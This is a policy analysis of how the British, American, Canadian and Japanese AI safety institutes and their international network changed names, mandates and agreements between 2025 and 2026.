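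By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, that the projects came from eight countries, and that a second round would open that summer. However, the institute later wrote on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

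### How observers read the change

Meyer thought the new mission looked like part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The timing and the disclaimer on free speech support his reading, and Kyle made a point of crediting American companies in Munich with leading the way on security risks. But Washington did not rename its own institute until June, so Britain was not copying an American model. The British institute also continued its research on loss of control and political persuasion, which suggests it did not fully adopt American priorities. The renaming may have been a signal, but it changed the wording much more than the research.

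Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sided with the government. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in the press release. The tests published in 2024 mostly support this claim, since they concentrated on hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous agents and safeguards, but the founding documents set a broader remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Sunak had set the institute up to examine "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

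Others saw a retreat from harms that already affected the public. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Independent he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been removed from the institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Their criticism is strongest on accountability, because the government had publicly promised to test for bias and withdrew the promise without giving the job of testing frontier models to anyone else. They had less evidence that the institute was stopping important work, since it had published so little on bias in the previous year.

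The objection from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was about defence, although the group is sometimes counted with these critics. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to military and national security uses of frontier models. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries may extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give the systems a "clean chit" too early. She wanted the evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

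### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced such a partnership in the same press release. Kyle and Amodei had signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) the day before. It mainly covered using Anthropic's AI to help people find government information and services online. The two sides also intended to explore scientific research, secure supply chains for AI, support for start-ups, and the use of Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on conversations with Claude to show how people use AI at work.

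In the memorandum's one paragraph on the institute, DSIT and Anthropic said they would continue their joint research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems, but they did not promise any particular access, such as a minimum testing period before each release. The memorandum was voluntary and not legally binding, and it did not commit the government to buying anything.

Anthropic later reported that DSIT had selected it to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. The ministry was becoming a user of Claude while its own institute was testing Claude for dangers, the kind of closeness Khlaaf had warned about. There is no sign that this softened the tests. Beaumont reported that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, including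 new ways to defeat the safeguards entirely. Outsiders have to rely on the institute's own account, because it decides which results to publish.

Britain also stood to gain from combining the two relationships. Beaumont wrote that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute, so a developer that wanted British government business, or the prestige of a partnership, had a reason to keep cooperating. This incentive was weaker than a legal duty, which was becoming less likely by then.

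### The delayed AI bill

Labour had promised an AI law before it won the general election of July 2024. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In February 2024, Kyle, then in opposition, had said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing. The new government repeated its aim to regulate developers of the most powerful models in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned legislation, but gave no details of the requirements.

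The institute saw the bill as a way to stop depending on goodwill. In its anniversary review, it called the planned statutory footing "a critical step" toward the power and independence it needed. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, describes the first version as a narrow bill on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for evaluation. In 2025 ministers postponed it in favour of a wider bill that would also cover copyright. They did not expect the new bill to be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might come in May 2026.

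The narrow bill would have imposed most of its duties on American companies, so delaying it spared ministers a dispute with Washington, whether or not that was their motive. The delay also meant the institute lost its best prospect of compelling companies to give it access to their models. Copyright, which has nothing to do with testing models for dangerous abilities, was now tied to the same legislation and gave it a second set of opponents.

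The King's Speech on 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill, an omission that Jones (2026) called notable in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Ministers planned 37 other bills. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), one would give a legal basis to "sandboxes", in which businesses can try out new products, including AI products, while existing rules are temporarily relaxed.

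No statute prevented ministers from moving the institute. By mid-2026, it had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

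## The American centre, the technology agreements and the renamed network, June to December 2025

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its institute, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since January it had been unclear whether the allied institutes would still have an American counterpart after Trump's review of Biden's AI programmes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay inside NIST and continue to test models.

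Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he justified most of the remaining testing on national security grounds. The centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would examine AI systems from adversary countries for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and for foreign influence. It would develop its methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and act as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

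Much of the joint Claude test of 2024 would fit this list. Hacking and biology are on it, and testing safeguards fits the centre's task of finding vulnerabilities. The test's fourth subject, a model's ability to improve other machine-learning models, is not clearly covered. Neither is loss of control, which the UK institute continued to study. The words "such as" leave room for both, but "demonstrable" is a difficult standard to meet, because testers often cannot show that a risk is real until they have run the test.

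### What the task on foreign rules meant for allies

The last task Lutnick gave the centre was to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would also work with another part of NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". He did not mention the allied institutes.

The U.S. Department of Commerce had described a closer relationship in April 2024, when Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on AI safety. Its *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the two institutes would "work seamlessly with each other" on research, safety evaluations and guidance, and would exchange expert staff.

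The US centre now had to both oppose foreign rules and do joint science, and these jobs can conflict. If the UK institute or the EU AI Office found that an American model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, a scientific partner would want to check the result and repeat it. An official with orders to resist foreign regulation would also see evidence that another government could use to justify a rule. Allies therefore had some reason to hesitate before sharing early findings or half-formed policies with the centre.

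Standards raise a similar difficulty. Institutes that agree on how to test a model have partly written a standard, and regulators often build standards into their rules. An American body that aims at dominance has a national interest in which method the others adopt, beyond its accuracy.

These are inferences from the centre's instructions, which leave room for cooperation. Lutnick objected to burdensome and unnecessary rules, not to all rules, and commerce ministries ordinarily defend their own companies abroad. He also kept the subjects on which the American and British institutes had worked together most.

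Unlike most of the allied institutes, the EU AI Office had rules of its own to defend. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, two months after Lutnick's announcement, and the US government went on to press the EU over its rules. The office had been building evaluation tools with the US centre since 2024, but from August 2026 it was to enforce the kind of regulation that the centre had orders to guard against. South Korea was in a similar but milder position, with an AI law that parliament had passed but was not yet in force.

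### Three agreements in two months

In September and October 2025 the United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with each of Britain, Japan and South Korea. These memoranda cover science and technology broadly, from quantum computing to telecommunications, and each includes a short passage on the US centre and the ally's institute.

Britain signed its agreement at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. The full text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. The Japanese text, in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), bears the names of Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Onoda Kimi, Japan's science minister. Kratsios also signed the Korean agreement, with the science minister Bae Kyung-hoon. The table's date for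 the Korean agreement comes from the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The agreement's terms come from the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) and Digital Watch's summary, *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*.

| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
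|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 |
| Aim for the two institutes | "Secure AI innovation" | AI innovation, through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" | Innovation in measurement and standards |
| Work for the two institutes | Measurement and standards; understanding the most advanced models; exchanging staff | Measurement and industry standards; understanding advanced models and uses in particular sectors | Joint work on measurement and standards |
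| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Money committed | None | None | None |

The White House described the passages on the AI institutes more narrowly than the agreements did. In the British memorandum, the two governments intended to work on "advancing" the partnership between their institutes. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) described the deal as one that "strengthens and refocuses" that partnership. By October the idea of refocusing was in a signed text, in which Japan agreed to "advancing and refocusing" its institute's partnership with the US centre. The White House then summarised the Japanese and Korean passages as a refocusing on "metrology and standards innovation" (metrology is the science of measurement). It left out the Japanese text's reference to understanding advanced models, and so understated what Japan had kept.

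The British and Japanese texts still provide for less cooperation than the British–American memorandum of April 2024, under which the institutes intended to run at least one joint test. Neither text provides for joint tests or access to unreleased models. The British text keeps staff exchanges, but the Japanese passage on the institutes does not mention them. Standards, the most common subject, were also the area in which Lutnick had told the US centre to seek dominance. But better measurement is useful to any institute, and the British aim of understanding "the most advanced model capabilities" is close to what the UK institute was already doing.

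The agreements placed these passages alongside commitments on trade and regulation, so any ally that had wanted to keep its institute's science separate from American trade policy now had both in one document. Washington agreed with both Britain and Japan to advance "pro-innovation" AI policy and to promote exports of the full range of AI products, from hardware to models. The White House said it would work with South Korea to reduce "operational burdens" on technology companies and digital platforms, the closest of the three to Lutnick's instruction on foreign rules.

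The British and Japanese agreements created no legally binding obligations, committed no money and left existing agreements unchanged. Either side could leave by written notice, which took effect after 180 days if the two could not agree on a date. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the Korean agreement was also non-binding and unfunded. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that the new memoranda had much in common with non-binding documents from earlier administrations. He thought they could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that tangible results might take years. Meanwhile, the State Department had closed the office that negotiated and oversaw scientific agreements.

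Kratsios presented the agreements as an alternative to multilateral work. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," he said in Japan, adding that the United States sought bilateral agreements instead. The Network has no power to govern, so he may not have been referring to it. But an administration that prefers to deal with allies one at a time has less reason to invest in a group of ten.

### How the British agreement stalled

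The Japanese memorandum took effect once both sides had signed it, but the British one would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement that London and Washington had reached in May 2025 (Section III). The British passage on the institutes therefore depended on negotiations about goods and tariffs.

The US used the condition within three months. On 16 December Kratsios wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. He cited Section III, according to *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in China Daily. Both outlets cite press reports that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial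 goods, and Xinhua also mentions digital regulation. The British government replied that it looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible". Peter Kyle, who had renamed the UK institute in February and was now business secretary, had held trade talks in Washington the week before.

News reports called this a suspension, but the memorandum may never have fully taken effect, given the condition. Washington also did not need to give the 180 days' notice that ending the memorandum might have required.

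The reported American complaints do not include AI testing. By December 2025 Britain had declined to sign the Paris declaration, renamed its institute, postponed its AI bill and agreed to advance the institutes' partnership. All four steps suited the US administration, whatever the motives for each, but they did not protect the technology agreement from a dispute over food standards and online rules. Staying close to the United States could achieve only so much, because an AI institute can match American wording on AI but has no influence over its government's farm or tax policy.

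The pause probably did little damage to the institutes. The paused memorandum did not affect existing agreements, so the pause did not cancel the 2024 memorandum on joint testing. Britain lost a statement of political support for cooperation that the earlier one already covered.

Talks on the US-UK technology deal resumed in early 2026, but reportedly without progress on AI, the part that mattered to the institutes. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report of 25 February that officials were discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a longer summary of the same report, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not moving and that the Financial Times's sources thought the revived deal fragile. RIA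 Novosti is a Russian state news agency and has an interest in friction between London and Washington, but its account agrees with the Reuters summary where the two overlap.

The revival was still only partial by late October 2026, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The two governments remained stuck on online safety rules and on Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduced such taxes, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had signalled he was willing to discuss Britain's. Companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure, but Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges had since fallen through.

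In June 2026 Kyle suggested at a conference in Brussels that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). Such a partnership would clearly be a hedge, though at that point it was only a suggestion.

### Japan and South Korea

The other two agreements did not stall, but officials mostly announced progress in other fields. *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026), a White House fact sheet from March, says the two countries were using the October agreement to make biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains more resilient.

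On 29 October 2025, the day after the governments signed, Japan's institute agreed its own memorandum with the American developer Anthropic, which it announced in *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The two would exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Anthropic could offer Japan access to its models, which a science agreement between governments could not, because the developer decides who sees them. The announced purpose, however, was to share methods, which is less than a promise of early access.

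South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group when Bae met Kratsios in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026) reports that the group would have subcommittees for particular technologies, including AI, and that the two governments planned to announce results at a joint committee in the second half of 2026. The Korean science ministry and the State Department would coordinate the group. The two governments were still organising these discussions four months after signing the memorandum, so Donovan's warning that results could take years looks sound.

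### San Diego and the new name

The Network met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. It then took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, says the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology.

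The announcement lists the Network's ten members, which are unchanged since San Francisco and still include the United States, but not the delegations that travelled to San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's later account of the discussions, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, refers to members, researchers and people from industry but names no delegations either. Neither document mentions the US centre, so it is uncertain whether the centre attended.

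The official reasons do not explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name. MLex mentioned the removal in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British announcement uses "safety" only when giving the old name, and never uses "risk". The old name had also become inaccurate, because Britain and the United States, the members with the longest record of joint testing, no longer called their bodies safety institutes, and the EU AI Office had never been one.

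American preferences are still the most likely explanation for the network's new name. It came six months after Lutnick renamed the US centre, and the technology agreements also used the word "measurement". It would have been awkward for the US centre to represent its government in a group named after a term the government had dropped. But Britain had also dropped "safety" and so had its own reasons to like the new name, and no member has publicly described American pressure. The Canadian, Japanese and South Korean institutes kept "safety" in their own names after the network removed it.

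### The purpose in 2024 and in 2025

The network's members had listed research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI first in their November 2024 mission statement, ahead of common testing practices, shared guidance and inclusion. Six months earlier, governments had called the field "AI safety science" in the Seoul statement, published by the South Korean president's office.

The Network's stated purpose is now to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities". Common testing practices have become central, and risks are no longer included. British ministers also justified the work commercially, arguing that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, which would bring new jobs and business opportunities. The new wording comes from a press release and an article by the UK institute, which are looser documents than a mission statement.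 Small differences in wording therefore deserve little weight, but the omission of risk is a larger change.

The technical discussions show the same shift, and also how much of the old work continued. The UK institute listed eight points on which members agreed. Several match what the American and British testers had done with Claude in 2024. For example:

- Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
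- If they want to know the best a model can do, they should adjust prompts and settings to bring that out. If they want to know how it performs in ordinary use, they should test it under those conditions.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts of the tests.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are.

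The members also agreed that evaluators should test models in different languages and cultural settings, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This keeps part of the 2024 aim of inclusion, but applies it to the content of tests rather than to sharing information and tools with less developed countries.

The members left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the system being tested could lead to harm in the real world. A tester worried about cyberattacks, for example, would identify which steps of an attack a criminal now finds hard and then test whether the AI model helps with those. The members noted that risk models tie a test to a concrete scenario, but some participants argued against requiring them because evaluations do not always measure risk, as when a tester runs an AI model on a public benchmark.

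That objection is correct, and a general body for measuring AI can reasonably accept it. It would have been odd for safety institutes to leave this open, because they tested models to find out whether the models could cause harm. A test without a theory of harm can rank models by ability, but a minister would learn much less from it about whether to worry about one of them.

The participants also did not settle how much testers should publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The UK institute had already faced this question in 2024, when it withheld its biology results on Claude.

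### Whether the US centre stayed engaged

The agreements and the new name kept the United States in the Network and kept the US centre named as a partner in official texts. Continued American membership had some value because most frontier models are made in the United States. The neutral language of measurement also removed one easy reason for the country to leave.

Joint testing is a stricter measure of engagement. The joint test of Claude in autumn 2024 shows what full participation looked like. It came out of the April 2024 memorandum and the centre's agreement with Anthropic, both of which predate the technology agreements and the Network. The British and Japanese agreements of 2025 added no tests, and the two British accounts of San Diego do not record a joint test between the US centre and other members.

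The centre could therefore remain in good standing while doing very little with most of the allies. Britain was better placed than the others because it had an earlier joint testing agreement and a testing record that made it useful to the Americans. Its new role as coordinator gave it more influence over the Network's methods, and it planned to lead the writing of more detailed guidance in 2026, but the role gave it no say over the US centre's time or any developer's models. A member that wanted American help in testing an unreleased model still needed the centre's cooperation and the company's permission each time.

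## Canada, Japan and South Korea, 2025 to 2026

Canada, Japan and South Korea still called their bodies AI safety institutes at the end of 2026, after Britain, the United States and the Network had dropped "safety" from their names. Mark Carney became Canada's prime minister in March 2025, Lee Jae-myung became South Korea's president in June, and Takaichi Sanae became Japan's prime minister in October. Each new leader inherited an institute from a predecessor and could have renamed or closed it for reasons unrelated to US policy.

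| | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in English | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Japan AI Safety Institute | Korea AI Safety Institute |
| Head | None named on the institute's own page | Murakami Akiko, first director, from 2024 | Kim Myung-joo, term to November 2027 |
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute of its own; the cabinet's AI plan sets tasks for it | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
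| Mandate | Advance the science of AI safety so that government can act on the risks | Develop ways to evaluate AI, write guidance and, increasingly, evaluate advanced models | Study AI risks, evaluate systems and cooperate with other institutes |
| Power to regulate | None | None | None |

Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, began a three-year term as the first director of South Korea's institute in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). The Canadian institute has no comparable public figure, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, usually speaks for it in public. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the Canadian institute's research programme, appointed Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis as the programme's co-directors, according to Brooks's *Nicolas Papernot and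 Catherine Régis appointed co-directors* (2024).

### Canada moves toward growth

When Canada launched its institute in November 2024, innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne said people who use AI "need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure". According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, he expected this trust to encourage adoption, and adoption to raise productivity. The government was therefore already justifying AI safety on commercial grounds before Trump returned to office.

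Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, and in his first speech in the job he promised less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) links the change to Washington, reporting that warnings about AI faded as Trump took office and several countries, including Canada, turned to its economic benefits. The timing fits, but Carney's new government also had its own reasons to talk about growth.

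The official description of the institute barely changed. Late in 2025 its host ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), briefed Solomon for questions in Parliament. The briefing, *Question Period Note* (2025), includes the line "Ensuring safety is critical to building public trust in AI systems" in his suggested answer. The ministry acknowledged that the Paris summit had put more emphasis on adoption and innovation, but wrote that Canada and its closest allies still recognised the importance of building trust.

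The Canadian AI Safety Institute also kept loss of control in its remit. Its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists among its concerns systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Britain's institute still studied the same danger.

### Research that Washington would not have chosen

The Canadian institute puts much of its effort into funding outside research. CIFAR awards grants to Canadian and foreign researchers for projects they propose themselves. ISED reports ten grants for high-risk ideas in June 2025, on subjects including combating misinformation and developing trustworthy models aligned with human values. In November CIFAR started two longer projects. One is on AI-generated content in the justice system, where a court may have to judge whether a recording is real. The other is on bias against dialects, which can make a model work less well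 for linguistic minorities.

Canada announced money for work on misinformation and bias after Vance had attacked European misinformation rules in Paris and Kyle had put bias outside the British institute's focus. The sums were small, and US officials may not have noticed, but a government trying to match American priorities would hardly have chosen these topics.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out the government-directed projects. ISED counts 13, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous AI agents, safe robots and new benchmarks for AI models. The institute also contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the Network's multilingual tests, which Singapore and Britain led. It co-leads the Network's research on AI-generated content with Australia, and it hosted the group's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver.

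Canada's institute mainly does research, along with some testing. ISED's note mentions joint evaluation exercises with other institutes but no test of an unreleased American model. In July 2026, 20 months after it opened, the institute published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share about their tests.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Canadian institute's most prominent dealings with an American developer followed a fatal shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying conversations but had not told the police.

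Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reports that Altman agreed to report on new systems for identifying high-risk users, and that Solomon would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise him. On 10 April the minister announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, and he promised "accountability", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

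The protocols are OpenAI's internal procedures, and they presumably cover how it flags dangerous users and decides when to call the police. An evaluator can use them to judge how the company handles threats, but not to learn what its next model can do, which is the purpose of early access.

In *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (2026), the health ethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon argued that Canada had settled for too little, because Altman had offered internal changes in place of government oversight. The offers included reporting threats directly to the federal police and giving Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. Bélisle-Pipon's criticism is fair as a legal matter, since OpenAI volunteered these measures and could withdraw them. But public anger and a minister's specific demand gave a small institute access to a large American company's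 procedures within weeks, without help from Washington. The episode gives Ottawa little to build on, because it depended on a scandal.

The Canadian institute's formal developer agreement is with Cohere, a Toronto company. An agreement with a domestic company is harder for a foreign government to disrupt, but it does not give the institute access to the American models that other institutes most want to test.

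### The Canadian strategy of June 2026

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, puts protecting Canadians first among its six "pillars" and calls for a "safety-first approach grounded in law". Under the strategy, Canada would expand its AI institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and run "transparent evaluations of AI models".

Public opinion explains much of the emphasis. ISED cites findings that 36% of Canadians considered AI harmful to society, 34% considered it good, and half saw it as a threat to humanity. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. The government wanted the share of businesses that use AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, which is difficult if customers and workers distrust the technology. "Trust is not a brake on innovation," the ministry wrote, repeating Champagne's 2024 argument in stronger language.

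The promised laws deal mainly with privacy, children's safety online, deepfakes and chatbots, and would not give the institute power to demand access to unreleased models. The government also planned a certificate to help people identify trustworthy AI products, which the British institute had refused to offer from the start. ISED did not say whether the institute would award it. If the institute did, it would become responsible for assurances that evaluators usually avoid giving, because testing cannot show that a product has no faults.

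The strategy's foreign policy is a hedge. ISED describes AI as a field "dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies, and warns that dependence on foreign models can give others leverage. Canada and Germany had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share infrastructure and research and to set common standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI. The ministry's list of partnerships includes AI safety work with Britain, governance work with France, a broad agreement with the EU, and shared evaluation expertise with Australia's institute. It covers Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East but has no entry for the United States.

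In September the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. LawZero aims to build AI that is safe by design and could oversee other systems. If it succeeds, Canada would have its own safety technology. However, LawZero cannot give the Canadian institute access to unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

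### Solomon's language in late 2026

By the autumn Solomon sounded much more open to regulation than he had in 2025, when he played it down. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, reports that he called worries about AI's consequences "real concerns" and pointed to regulatory measures in his government's privacy legislation. A week later he described the growing appetite for regulation as a "good thing", according to CityNews. When asked whether AI threatened human existence, he said only that the government took all the risks seriously.

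Solomon also wanted an international body to test models before release. Carney had proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and that Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would work with countries including Canada on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. A joint board might have more influence with developers than a small national institute, but no one had set one up. When reporters asked in December whether it would definitely go ahead, Solomon replied that Canada was "working with our allies".

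Relations with Washington were poor by then. Canada had pulled out of trade talks in August, and Trump had tried to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". At the UN in September, Trump said he would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Solomon declined to comment on the change, adding that Canadians were "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things". He was not talking about the institute, but the remark helps explain why an American-style change of name would have been hard to justify to Canadians.

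Security became more prominent in the institute's work. On 3 December, Solomon announced C$2 million for its research on cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems that had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Canada used both terms, whereas Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) quotes Solomon saying that "both AI safety and cybersecurity are urgent matters".

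### Japan enlarges its institute

In an overview of its work published in July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) traces its founding to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began with the G7 in 2023 to agree principles for advanced AI. In its 2024 innovation strategy, the government designated the institute "the central institution for AI Safety in Japan", a phrase the institute was still quoting in July 2025.

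Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025, and the cabinet adopted its first national plan under the law in December. The government preferred what it called soft law, in which companies regulate themselves with the help of official guidelines. The state would step in mainly against malicious businesses, by investigating them, giving them instructions and publishing information about them. Japan had long leaned toward light regulation, so this approach can be explained without the US policy reversal.

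Japan's institute grew under a government that wanted light regulation. Officials said in a draft plan that its staff of roughly 30 should double "immediately", according to The Legal Wire. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that the government wanted to dispel public concern about criminal misuse and false information. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister indicated the institute could approach the size of Britain's, around 200 people, and concentrate on security and evaluation. It would not adopt the British institute's name.

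Japan's reason for expanding its institute is close to Canada's. A country that avoids strict rules still needs a way to convince people that AI products are safe, and a technical body that tests without imposing penalties suits that purpose. JD Supra similarly describes the institute as support for Japan's "adoption-first approach".

### Guidance or testing in Japan

Up to early 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute mostly helped other organisations test AI. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) groups the institute's main activities under evaluation methods and guides, international standards, cooperation abroad and work with industry. The institute's products include an evaluation environment, a set of tools companies can use to check their own systems.

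In April the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) published the conclusions of a task force on improving these tools. The members, who came from Japanese and international organisations with experience of building or running AI, worried that AI without proper controls can harm users and damage its developer's reputation, while too many controls can produce "safe but inconvenient AI", which drives users away and costs so much that the business fails. They wanted balanced evaluation that leads to AI people trust and use. This approach is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but it is of little help in finding out whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid.

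Frontier models became a more urgent concern that spring. On 7 April Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and write working code to exploit them. Jiji Press's *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026) reports that by May the Japanese government had drawn up measures to protect 15 key infrastructure sectors. In June the government published a draft revision of a six-month-old national plan.

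Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) says the draft revision of Japan's AI strategy gave the country's AI institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Adnkronos, says Tokyo also planned to cooperate more with foreign government agencies and AI developers. The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July. *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Asia Today, describes the revision as a step beyond company self-regulation toward a government-led response.

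The word "security" appears more often in Japanese policy after these changes, as it does in Britain and the United States. In Japan the immediate cause was Mythos, an American company's product. The December plan had already called for a larger institute, so Mythos accelerated and redirected a decision the government had made for other reasons.

Some of Japan's most ambitious work on AI testing is happening outside the institute. In October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body, announced with two companies that it would deploy an "active evaluation platform". According to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026), the partners want to avoid fixed sets of test questions because developers can train their models on them.

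One component of NICT's system uses a language model specialised in Japanese to generate large numbers of new, risky prompts and send them to the model under test. It then checks whether the answers are discriminatory, offensive or helpful to a criminal, and produces an explanation. A second component searches a large collection of web pages for contradictions of the tested model's statements, which may reveal false claims or bias. The system can also generate training data to correct the faults it finds.

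One weakness of the platform is that it uses one AI system to grade another's answers. The partners plan to study how to keep those grades valid over time. They intend to start with models already available through Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, and to begin full operation in the next financial year. The platform will therefore be better at checking how released models behave in Japanese than at finding dangerous abilities in foreign models before their release.

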